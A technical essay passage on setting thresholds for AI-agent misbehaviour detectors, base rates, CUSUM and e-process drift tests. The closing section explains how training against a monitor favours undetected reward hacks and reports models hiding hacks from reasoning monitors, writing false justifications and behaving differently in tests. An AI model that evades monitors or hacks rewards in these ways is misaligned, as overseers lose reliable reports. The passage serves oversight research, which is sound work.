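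*Agentic Commerce Bench* had this problem when it set a separate threshold for blocking purchases automatically. The target was to block at most 1% of clean sessions, but the detector blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% in three replications. Many clean sessions shared the highest score, so the only threshold that kept the rate strictly under 1% would have blocked nothing.

*PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns that a language-model agent's run is likely to fail, had the same problem with the opposite result. The researchers calibrated 48 trained detectors to a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 25 of them never raised an alarm on any test run. Successful runs had reached the highest risk level so often that the researchers had to set the threshold above it. On one benchmark, the method caught 84% of failures with false alarms on 8.8% of successes, though at another setting the false-alarm rate was 11.2%,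 slightly over the target. The researchers initially missed part of the problem because a rounding error counted scores tied with the calibration threshold as alarms, which inflated the detection and false-alarm rates of several detectors.

A finer score would remove many of the ties. For a language-model judge, an engineer could average several ratings of the same episode, or ask for a probability instead of a grade.

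### When misbehaviour is rare

Even a well-calibrated threshold can produce mostly false alarms if misbehaviour is rare. Belenky and colleagues' small network caught 83% of hacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Suppose it monitors 100,000 episodes, of which 1 in 1,000 is a hack. It would catch 83 of the 100 hacks, but it would also flag 4,995 (5%) of the 99,900 clean episodes. Only 83 of its 5,078 alarms, or 1.6%, would be real.

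The share of alarms that are real is the precision. If $\pi$ is the share of episodes that are bad, $T$ the true-positive rate and $F$ the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}.$$

This table gives the precision for that threshold and for two stricter ones with invented error rates:

| Share of episodes that are bad | 83% caught, 5% false positives | 50% caught, 0.5% false positives | 30% caught, 0.05% false positives |
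|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 9.1% | 38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17% | 1.0% | 5.7% |

Hacks made up about a third of Belenky and colleagues' test set, and at that prevalence 89% of the network's alarms would be real. Precision and F1 scores from a test set like this are very weak evidence of precision in deployment, because both scores depend on the share of hacks, which the researchers chose.

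*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of how early monitors detect rogue agents, calculates precision at a stated prevalence. Its language-model judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of normal runs, while a guard based on fixed patterns caught 86% and wrongly flagged 78%. With 8.1% of runs rogue, which the paper calls a realistic prevalence, 60% of the judge's alarms were real, compared with 8.9% of the guard's. If only 1 run in 1,000 were rogue, the judge's precision would drop to 1.7%.

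Computer security researchers met this problem much earlier. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector flagged all the intrusion records and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 normal records, 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

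Axelsson also considered how people respond to false alarms. Nobody had tested this experimentally in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm when half of its warnings are false. A reviewer of agent episodes who finds one hack per 61 alarms would probably stop reading carefully, so the detection rate would overstate the share of hacks that the reviewer notices.

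### What a second check adds

Writing the calculation in odds makes it easier to see how much a second check would help:

$$\frac{\text{real alarms}}{\text{false alarms}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{T}{F}.$$

For the network, $T/F$ is 16.6, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into about 1 to 60. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates, makes mistakes independently of the network, and checks every episode the network flagged. This multiplies the odds by 16.6 again. The second detector confirms 69 of the 83 real alarms and about 250 of the 4,995 false ones, so precision rises from 1.6% to 22%, but the combined system misses 14 more hacks than the network alone.

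This works well only if the two detectors' false alarms are independent. If the same harmless oddities trigger both, so that the second detector confirms half of the first's false alarms instead of 5%, precision rises only to 2.7%.

Belenky and colleagues trained a second version of their network without the agents' written reasoning. This version caught 47% of the hacks that the main network caught and 29% of those the main network missed, so the two networks' errors on hacks were not independent. An alarm that required both networks to flag a hack would have caught 67 of 167 hacks, compared with 143 for the main network alone.

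A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence from the first. If an episode was flagged for unusual commands, hidden tests of the finished program would be a better second check than another model of the commands. A person can also read the episode, but this is usually the most expensive check.

### Choosing the operating point

The simplest way to choose a threshold is by how many episodes people can read. If an agent runs 100,000 episodes a week and the reviewers can read 200, the detector can flag about 0.2% of them. As long as misbehaviour is rare, nearly all of the flagged episodes will be false alarms, so 0.2% is also roughly the false-positive rate to calibrate for. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* takes this approach and cites earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which people could review only 2% of an agent's trajectories.

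In symbols, the engineer picks the threshold $t$ that solves

$$\max_t\; T(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(t)\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which uses this rule for monitors of language-model agents, warns that a limit on the overall rate does not protect each group of tasks. Suppose 90% of episodes are coding tasks with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and 10% are data-entry tasks with a rate of 0.55%. The overall rate is 0.1%, but anyone using the agent for data entry gets eleven times as many interruptions per episode. Separate limits for each group would fix this, but each group then needs enough clean episodes of its own.

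A larger review budget doesn't always increase detection. *Agentic Commerce Bench* reports fraud detection rates of 26% with a budget of 1%, 44% with budgets of both 5% and 10%, and 69% with a budget of 20%.

If the number of reviewers can change, the engineer can compare the cost of reviewing with the cost of a miss. Take the three thresholds in the table, with 100,000 episodes and 1 in 1,000 bad:

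| Threshold | Alarms to review | Hacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 83% caught, 5% false positives | 5,078 | 17 |
| 50% caught, 0.5% false positives | 550 | 50 |
| 30% caught, 0.05% false positives | 80 | 70 |

Moving from the strictest threshold to the middle one catches 20 more hacks and takes 470 more reviews, or about 23 reviews per hack. The loosest threshold catches another 33 but takes about 137 more reviews for each. If a review costs $50, the strictest threshold is cheapest when a miss costs less than about $1,200, and the loosest is cheapest when a miss costs more than about $6,900. This assumes that reviewers recognise every hack they review in time to prevent the damage. A miss could easily cost more than $6,900 if the agent can delete a production database, but probably wouldn't if the worst it can do is write an unhelpful summary.

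When people review episodes in batches, the engineer can also limit the share of false alarms directly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all $m$ episodes from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the first $k$ episodes. Bates and colleagues prove that, for conformal p-values, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged episodes at or below $q$, again on average over calibration sets. When anomalies are rare, the procedure requires many clean calibration episodes. For example, flagging 50 of 100,000 episodes with $q = 0.5$ requires p-values of 0.00025 or less, and so at least 3,999 of them.

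Combining p-values into a single verdict on a whole batch is riskier. Fisher's method, a standard way to do this, assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values are all computed from the same calibration set of clean episodes. If the scores in that set are unusually low, every new episode looks suspicious. Bates and colleagues show that when a large batch contains three times as many episodes as the calibration set, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. They also derive a correction.

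### Why no detector catches everything

A detector with well-calibrated false alarms can still be useless against a particular kind of misbehaviour. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that every detector has this weakness, even one that uses the exact distribution of normal behaviour. For any score, there is some abnormal distribution on which the true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate at every threshold, so the detector does no better than chance. The proof requires only that different cases sometimes have the same score.

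The proof works because a score loses information when it reduces a whole episode to one number. An abnormal agent can change what was lost without changing the distribution of scores. Suppose the reference policy opens one of ten files uniformly at random, and one of the files contains the answers to a test. An agent that always opens the answer file has a surprisal of 2.3 nats every time, and so does the reference policy. A detector based on surprisal would flag both equally often at any threshold.

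Looking at many episodes together would expose this agent, because the reference policy is very unlikely to open the same file 20 times in a row. But scoring the whole batch also reduces the batch to one number, so the theorem applies again and some other abnormal behaviour will go undetected.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no test is free of errors if an abnormal source can produce cases that the normal source could produce. This applies to most agents, because a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability could, in principle, produce any sequence of actions, including a hack.

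The theorem rules out the claim that a detector catches anomalies in general, so engineers have to specify which kinds of misbehaviour they want to catch and then test the detector on each. The theorem doesn't show that the behaviour a detector misses is likely or harmful. A detector that misses only strange combinations of harmless actions could still be very useful.

### Tests to run before relying on a detector

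The engineer should freeze the threshold before looking at the test results. Many published figures don't meet this standard. A true-positive rate at 5% false positives usually comes from a threshold chosen to give exactly 5% on the test set, and a false-positive rate at 95% detection comes from one chosen using the test anomalies. Both figures are useful for comparing detectors, but they don't measure how a threshold fixed in advance would perform.

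A detector with a high AUROC can still raise its alarm late if its threshold is strict. In Mittag and colleagues' tests on LunarLander, one fault made every change of state too large. PEDM had the highest matched-time AUROC for this fault (0.927), but because of its strict threshold, its alarm came 297 steps after the fault on average, out of a possible 334. The detector based on time-series features had a slightly lower AUROC (0.899) and a less strict threshold, and its alarm came after 27 steps.

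To test how well the detector catches misbehaviour that nobody anticipated, the engineer can leave out one kind of failure at a time during development, much as Quan and colleagues did with their six datasets. Holding out a random tenth of all the hacks makes a much easier test, because the detector will have seen close relatives of each one. Mittag and colleagues also recommend holding out kinds of anomaly because researchers can tune new detectors to a public set of faults. The engineer can hold out agents in the same way. Belenky and colleagues' data came from only three models, and they did not test whether their network works on others.

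False alarms need to be measured separately on clean episodes from unfamiliar tasks. If an agent that has only fixed bugs is asked to write documentation, every normal episode could look strange. If 0.1% of familiar clean episodes trigger an alarm but 4% of unfamiliar ones do, unfamiliar tasks will produce most of the false alarms even if they make up only 5% of episodes. Including clean episodes that resemble misbehaviour, such as honest failures, is also worthwhile, because leaving them out can make a detector look better than it is.

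Every rate should come with an interval. The 83% comes from 185 of 223 hacks and has a 95% interval of 77% to 87%. A false-positive rate of 5% on the 467 clean test runs has an interval of about 3.3% to 7.3%, even if the threshold had been fixed beforehand. For 100,000 episodes, that means 3,300 to 7,300 false alarms, which could change the number of reviewers needed from two to four. These intervals assume independent runs. When several runs share a task, the engineer should resample whole tasks instead of single runs, which usually gives a wider interval.

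If the detector is meant for more than one trained policy, the engineer should repeat the whole procedure on several, because training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce policies that behave differently. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each environment, fitted and calibrated the detectors separately for each, and counted each policy as one observation when calculating intervals. Suppose the true detection rate varies between policies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the engineer tests only one policy, the estimate of the average rate across all such policies has a standard error of at least 10 points, however many episodes the test includes. Testing ten policies can reduce the standard error to about 3 points, though the detection rate for a new policy could still easily be 10 points above or below the average.

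## Detecting slow change with sequential tests

A detector that judges each episode separately discards the evidence in any episode that scores just below the alarm threshold. This matters little when misbehaviour is dramatic, but a small, lasting change may never produce an episode that looks unusual on its own.

The three-action reference policy picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A detector that raises an alarm when a 100-step episode contains seven or more Cs gives a false alarm about once in 14,000 normal episodes, or 1.4 million steps. If the agent starts taking C 5% of the time, 23% of its episodes trigger the alarm, so the first alarm comes after about 430 steps on average. If the rate only doubles, to 2%, the average wait is about 25,000 steps. At 1.1% it is about 780,000 steps, more than half the average time between false alarms.

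The change was detectable much earlier. In 25,000 steps the reference policy takes C about 250 times, give or take 16, while the agent with the doubled rate takes it about 500 times. A sequential test finds the change sooner because it accumulates evidence across episodes.

### Building a CUSUM

The best-known sequential test for a change is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It adds up log-likelihood ratios, so the engineer must first specify the change to look for. Suppose the concern is that C's rate rises to 5% at A's expense, so the alternative policy $\pi_1$ is (0.86, 0.09, 0.05). Each A then adds $\ln(0.86/0.90)=-0.045$ to the sum, each B adds nothing, and each C adds $\ln 5=1.609$. While the agent follows the reference, the sum falls by 0.025 per step on average. Once the agent follows $\pi_1$, the sum rises on average by 0.041 per step, which is the KL divergence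 of $\pi_1$ from the reference.

A plain running sum would react far too late. After 10,000 normal steps it would be at about −248, and it would need about 6,000 steps after the change just to climb back to zero. CUSUM avoids this by never letting the total go below zero:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}\right).$$

The test raises an alarm when the running total $S_t$ reaches a level $h$. A single C raises the total from 0 to 1.609, and about 35 As bring it back to 0. The reference policy takes C about once in 100 steps, so the total usually returns to zero before the next C. At a rate of 5%, Cs arrive about every 20 steps, and the total keeps climbing. The last step at which the total was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began, which helps a reviewer decide where to start reading.

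### How long detection takes

Raising $h$ makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the usual way to measure false alarms, which is the average number of steps before one occurs when nothing has changed. Call this number $\gamma$. For a known change in independent data, a classical result by Gary Lorden from 1971 puts the average delay at no less than about

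$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains the bound in terms of evidence. Each step after the change adds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ nats of evidence on average, and a detector that allows only one false alarm in $\gamma$ steps must accumulate about $\ln\gamma$ nats before it raises an alarm.

With one false alarm per million steps, $\ln\gamma$ is 13.8. If C's rate rises at A's expense, the bound gives:

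| New rate of C | KL divergence per step | Delay in steps | Extra Cs before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0414 | about 330 | 13 |
| 2% | 0.00392 | about 3,500 | 35 |
| 1.1% | 0.000049 | about 282,000 | 282 |

CUSUM detects the large change only a little faster than the threshold of seven Cs per episode does, but it detects the doubled rate about seven times as fast.

The smaller the rise in C's rate, the more extra Cs the agent takes before the test detects it. If each C deletes a file that somebody needed, the smallest rises therefore do the most damage before detection. For a small rise $\delta$, the KL divergence is roughly $51\delta^2$, so halving the rise makes the delay about four times as long, and the agent takes about twice as many extra Cs in that time.

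The figures in the table are approximations that hold when $\gamma$ is very large, and they are too pessimistic for the smallest change. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, gives exact formulas for a continuous version of the problem, in which the evidence is a steady drift plus Gaussian noise. Writing $D$ for the KL divergence per step,

$$\text{delay}=\frac{h-1+e^{-h}}{D},\qquad \gamma=\frac{e^{h}-h-1}{D}.$$

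These formulas give delays of about 230, 1,900 and 61,000 steps for the three changes, with 9, 19 and 61 extra Cs. The two calculations differ most for the smallest change, because a CUSUM tuned to a rate of 1.1% moves so slowly that the engineer can set $h$ at about 4 and still get a million steps between false alarms. Setting $h$ at $\ln\gamma$, here 13.8, always meets the false-alarm target but can delay detection much longer than necessary. In both calculations, the smaller deviation produces more extra Cs before the alarm.

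No other test would do much better. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, recounts the proof that CUSUM reaches the bound as $\gamma$ grows, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure of delay. That measure assumes the least helpful possible observations before the change. Moustakides defends this worst-case assumption for cases where whatever triggers the change also influences the earlier observations, which could easily be true of an agent that discovers a loophole while working.

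Running many copies of the agent shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the damage. If a thousand copies of one policy all change together and the engineer combines their evidence, each copy runs for only 282 of the 282,000 steps, but together they still take 282 extra Cs. When even a few dozen extra Cs would be unacceptable, a person or an automated system has to check each C before it takes effect.

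### When the engineer expects the wrong change

A CUSUM tuned to one change can be slow to detect another. If the increments are set for a 5% rate, the total drifts upwards only when C's true rate is above 2.5%. At a true rate of 2% it drifts downwards, so an alarm requires a chance cluster of Cs, and the wait is several times as long as with a CUSUM tuned to 2%.

This CUSUM can also miss a change entirely. It stays at zero for the agent that always takes A, and so has stopped making the safety checks that B represents. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on reusing language-model agents' earlier reasoning, reports, citing other work, that a badly tuned CUSUM can take longer to detect a change than to raise a false alarm.

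Engineers can run several CUSUMs at once, such as one for a large rise in C, one for a small rise and one for a fall in B. To keep the combined rate at one false alarm per million steps, each of the three should raise a false alarm only once every three million steps. This increases the evidence each one needs by $\ln 3$, or 1.1 nats, which is about 8%. If changes can happen only at known moments, such as model updates, Moustakides shows that resetting the total only at those moments speeds up detection, but the gain is substantial only when those moments are rare.

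When engineers can't write down $\pi_1$, they have to use some other score in the CUSUM, such as a classifier's output. Itkin proves that any such score accumulates evidence more slowly than the log-likelihood ratio, unless it is a rescaled or shifted version of that ratio. If a score accumulates a quarter of the available evidence per step, the detection delay is about four times as long. This may help explain why the CUSUM detector in OOD-RL-Bench did no better than chance on average.

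Itkin measured the shortfall on language models by trying to detect when a model starts making things up. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the lower bound on detection delay was about 1.3 tokens. A trained network caught fewer than a third of the cases and took 11 to 13 tokens to detect those. Its score captured less than a quarter of the evidence in its inputs.

### Rewards that depend on one another

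The formulas above assume independent data, but a CUSUM built from action probabilities still works fairly well when the data are dependent. Each ratio is conditioned on the current state, so it averages 1 under the reference policy regardless of what happened before. Rewards are harder to monitor because each state affects the next, which makes rewards correlated, and there is usually no formula for how one reward depends on the last. For example, a running robot that loses its balance earns less at every step until it recovers.

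Greenberg and Mannor get around this by treating a whole episode of $T$ rewards as a single observation with $T$ measurements. Episodes are independent of one another even though the steps within them are not, so the recorded episodes are enough to estimate the mean reward at every step and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ between steps. If the rewards are normally distributed and every step's mean falls by the same amount, they prove that the most powerful test uses the weighted sum

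$$s=\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}x,$$

where $x$ holds the rewards and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The test reports a deterioration when $s$ is too low.

A two-step episode shows why the weights help. Suppose the rewards are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The inverse covariance gives them weights of 1 and 0.01. If both means fall by 1, the weighted sum falls by 1.01, which is about one standard deviation. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is only about a fifth of a standard deviation. A test on the plain sum would therefore need about 25 times as many episodes to detect the change as a test on the weighted sum.

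In this example, using only the first reward also works better than adding up both. Greenberg and Mannor saw the same effect in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose rewards are noisier late in the episode. For some changes, the standard tests did better with the first 100 steps than with a full episode of 1,000 steps, or even ten full episodes.

The false-alarm rate is also hard to control, because the monitor runs its test many times per episode on overlapping stretches of data. Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeatedly from the recorded data. They draw whole episodes at random, join them into a simulated monitoring run, and record the smallest p-value from all the tests in that run, including those that fall in the middle of an episode. They repeat this many times and set the threshold so that the smallest p-value falls below it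 in only 5% of the runs. Drawing single steps instead of whole episodes would destroy the correlations between steps and give a misleading threshold.

The resulting false-alarm rates were close to the intended 5% per monitoring run. Each run lasted 50 episodes in HalfCheetah and 30 in Humanoid, where a simulated person has to walk without falling. When the researchers raised the penalty for movement in either environment, their tests detected the change in all 100 runs, usually within a few episodes. A test on the mean reward, an ordinary CUSUM and Hotelling's test (a standard test for a change in several means) detected it far less often.

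Each monitor used both a short and a long window of past episodes. In HalfCheetah, a 30% rise in the penalty was quickly detectable in the short window, but a 10% rise was detectable only in the long window.

The weighting can also hide a drop in most rewards if the heavily weighted ones rise slightly. This happened when the researchers lengthened the pole in Pendulum, a balancing task. A variant that sums only the worst 90% of the time steps after weighting performed better with stronger gravity in HalfCheetah, but not with the longer pole. Running that variant alongside the mean and Hotelling's test gave reasonable results for every change they tried.

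These tests detect falling rewards, but a reward hack usually makes the proxy reward rise. To catch hacking, an engineer would have to apply them to another signal, such as a held-out measure or an anomaly score. Greenberg and Mannor point out that the method works on any signal that comes in episodes.

### Tests that stay valid whenever anyone looks

An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if someone runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. An engineer who repeats it after every observation will eventually get an alarm even if nothing has changed.

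Anytime-valid tests allow continuous checking. The easiest way to understand them is as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Start with a stake of 1 and multiply it at each step by $\pi_1(a)/\pi_0(a)$. In the three-action example, an A multiplies the stake by 0.956, a B leaves it unchanged and a C multiplies it by 5. Under the reference policy the average multiplier is

$$0.90\times0.956+0.09\times1+0.01\times5=1,$$

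so the game is fair. A result called Ville's inequality states that in a fair game, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore look at the stake as often as they like and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. Statisticians call the stake an e-process. The bettor can also change the bet at every step on the basis of earlier data, so nobody has to specify $\pi_1$ in advance.

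*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compares an e-process with a rolling z-test, which Li describes as the usual way to check for changes in a language-model judge. The z-test compares the average of recent observations with a baseline after each new observation and raises an alarm at the 5% level. On streams with no drift, it raised false alarms 75% of the time on a dataset of assistant responses and 67% on a dataset of summaries. The e-process stayed within its 10% limit on false alarms, raising them on 3% of the assistant-response streams.

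The z-test's problem is its threshold, which could be recalibrated for repeated use, as Greenberg and Mannor did with their bootstrap. Li similarly calibrated the threshold of Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, on 60 separate streams without drift. The test stayed within the same 10% limit. But when Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, Page–Hinkley detected the change in only 8% of runs on the first dataset, compared with 97% for the e-process.

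An e-process works poorly if it starts long before the change. During normal operation, the stake in the three-action example shrinks by about 2.5% per step, so after 10,000 steps almost nothing is left to bet. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an e-detector, which places a new stake of 1 at every step and adds up the current value of all the bets. Raising an alarm when the total reaches $\gamma$ guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ steps between false alarms. Tracking only the most successful bet instead of the total gives a form of CUSUM, which is why $h=\ln\gamma$ is always safe.

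All these guarantees require knowing what normal data look like. Zhou and colleagues estimate this from a sample, so their guarantee is exact only as the sample size approaches infinity, although 30 observations were enough in their experiments. They tested the method on software that drafts clinical notes, using records from before and after a known model update. Monitors that learned what to bet on during the test detected the update sooner than monitors that tracked a fixed measure.

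### Thresholds set on another model

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a detector tuned on one language model works on others. The models had to track things like budgets and warehouse stock over 100-turn conversations in which the questions became harder at set points. In the main test of the detectors, a program gave the model a correct summary of the situation at each turn. Şenol developed the detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM on accuracy caught the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A rule based on the coherence of the model's reasoning flagged 11 of the 18 with Llama and 16 of the 18 with Gemma, but it also flagged conversations in which the difficulty stayed the same (6 of 12 with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma).

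Besides the change of model, another problem was that the CUSUM couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later removed this limitation, and the new version caught 14 of 18 changes with Llama. However, it raised false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged conversations, after raising none on GPT-4o-mini, so thresholds need recalibrating for each model.

Short records also limit what any detector can find. In Şenol's simulations, a single 100-turn conversation was enough to reliably detect a fall in accuracy of about 50 percentage points, but the real falls were between 10 and 30. Pooling six conversations made a 20-point fall detectable, and pooling 18 made a 10-point fall detectable. For an agent that works in short episodes, this is a strong reason to keep one running total across episodes instead of resetting it for each one.

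### Rolling and fixed references

Normal behaviour changes too, so many monitors compare the latest scores with a rolling reference, such as the last 50 days. This can hide a slow change. Suppose an anomaly score normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 and starts rising by 0.02 a day. The average of the last 50 days lags about 25 days behind, so today's score is on average only about 0.5 above it, well below an alarm threshold of 3. After a year the score has risen by 7.3, but the gap is still 0.5. With a reference fixed at the start, the average score would have reached the threshold after 150 days.

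Sudden changes also become undetectable, though later. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) proves that once a lasting shift has filled the whole window, the chance of an alarm drops back to the ordinary false-alarm rate. A monitor that misses the shift while the window is filling can therefore flag it later only by chance. A CUSUM doesn't solve this, because its increments also return to normal once the window contains only data from after the shift. The proof assumes that normal scores are independent and identically distributed, which Helm and colleagues acknowledge was not true even in their own simulation.

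A fixed reference has the opposite problem. Helm and colleagues simulated a group of agents that learned from each other's answers, on questions whose correct answers sometimes changed. Limits set during an early period later raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only keeping up with the changes. Rolling limits avoided most of these alarms. But when one agent gradually began giving useless answers, the rolling limits moved with the group's behaviour, and the other agents' accuracy fell lastingly. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every slow harmful change.

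It therefore makes sense to keep both references. The rolling one is good at catching sudden changes without reacting to old, harmless ones, while the fixed one measures how far behaviour has moved in total. If only the fixed reference raises an alarm, behaviour has usually been changing slowly. The drawback is that every legitimate improvement in the agent requires a review.

Neither reference helps if the problem begins before the recording starts. When Şenol gave the models the full conversation instead of a summary, accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within twenty turns, even when the questions did not get harder. A monitor that used those twenty turns as its reference would have treated most of the decline as normal. For GPT-4o-mini, agreement between repeated answers fell only from 0.79 to 0.64, mostly after accuracy had dropped. The reasoning behind those answers became more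 similar across attempts, so a monitor that measured erratic reasoning would have recorded an improvement.

### Drift in the agent, the tasks or the scorer

A sequential test can show that scores have changed, but not why. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists possible sources of drift in a deployed language model, including the prompts, the model itself, the tools and user feedback. The scorer can also drift if it is a language-model judge run by an outside company, which may change without notice, whereas a formula that computes surprisal under a frozen reference policy changes only when somebody edits it.

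Engineers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Check | What a change in scores suggests |
|---|---|
| Score old recorded episodes again | The scorer has changed |
| Run the current agent on old tasks | The agent has changed |
| Run a saved copy of the old agent on new tasks | The tasks have changed |

The last two checks work only if the scorer has passed the first. Rerunning the old agent on the old tasks also helps, because different results would suggest that the tools or the environment changed.

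Li automated the first check. The judge regularly rescored a fixed set of answers that people had already labelled, and a separate e-process tracked the gap between its scores and theirs. Changes in the monitored system can't affect these old answers, so a growing gap must come from the judge. To test the method, Li told the judge to mark more strictly, which made the system's work look worse. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the system had also deteriorated. On the first dataset, the method correctly reported a change in the judge in 110 runs and wrongly reported a change only in the system in the other 10. On the second, it was right in all 120.

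The fixed, labelled answers must be rescored often enough to detect a change in the judge before the judge's harsher scores are mistaken for a decline in the system. In another test with an artificially harsher judge, rescoring one of 200 labelled answers after every fifth new item led to no wrong verdicts in 60 runs on the first dataset. With 50 labelled answers and a check after every twentieth item, the method wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the alarm for the system went off before the alarm for the judge.

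When both alarms go off close together, Li's rule reports only a change in the judge, on the grounds that a changed judge makes the other alarm unreliable. A real deterioration in the agent can therefore go unreported until someone repairs the judge and rescores the recent episodes.

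## When the agent's behaviour depends on the detector

The error rates in the previous sections rest on the assumption that an agent would behave the same way with a different detector, or with none. That assumption fails if engineers train the agent to keep its anomaly score low, because training then favours whatever misbehaviour the detector misses. It also fails if the agent acts differently when a situation looks like a test.

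### Training against a detector

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a detector raises an alarm seems an obvious way to prevent reward hacking. Suppose an agent works honestly in 90% of its episodes, hacks openly in 8% and hacks silently in 2%. A detector catches every open hack and no silent ones. Honest work earns a reward of 1 and a hack earns 2, with a penalty of 2 for each alarm. If training maximises the average reward minus half the KL divergence from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies each behaviour's starting probability by $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is its reward after any penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

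| | Honest | Open hacks | Silent hacks | Share of hacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 8% | 2% | 80% |
| Trained without the penalty | 55% | 36% | 9% | 80% |
| Trained with the penalty | 85% | 1% | 14% | 7% |

With the penalty, the agent hacks in 15% of episodes instead of 45%. But hacking is still 50% more common than before training, while the alarm rate has fallen from 8% to 1%. An engineer who relied on the alarm rate would think that training had almost eliminated hacking. The calculation doesn't assume that the agent knows about the detector or intends to evade it.

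This is why, when a detector is used in training, hacking needs to be measured with a second detector that played no part in it. Suppose the second detector catches 60% of hacks of either kind. Ignoring false alarms, it would flag 6% of episodes before training and 9% afterwards, correctly reflecting that hacking rose by half. It is worse than the first detector was at the start, but the penalty hasn't pushed the agent towards the hacks it misses.

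Google saw a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while hacking-associated features of the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

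If hacks rose in line with those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A monitor that counted hacking-related terms would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the agent to mention its hacks less often, although it comes from a single comparison.

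Written reasoning can mislead even when nobody penalises it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hint. Exame also reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is a reason to keep one detector that reads only the actions.

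Google avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. It does use them to find and repair flaws in its training environments. Repairing a flaw is better than penalising the hack that exploits it, because after the repair the hack earns no reward, whether or not a monitor detects it. Some selection for undetected hacks remains, because the remaining flaws are those whose exploitation the monitors missed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) discusses both direct training on written reasoning and indirect pressures of this kind.

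Instead of adding a penalty, developers can also choose a lower-risk training recipe in advance, as Deng and colleagues did with their simulator. This still selects for low scores on whatever detector labelled the hacks, but choosing among a few recipes should exert much less pressure than a penalty at every training step.

### Behaviour that changes with the context

The states an agent observes can include signs of a test, so the agent can act differently in tests and in deployment without any change to its policy.

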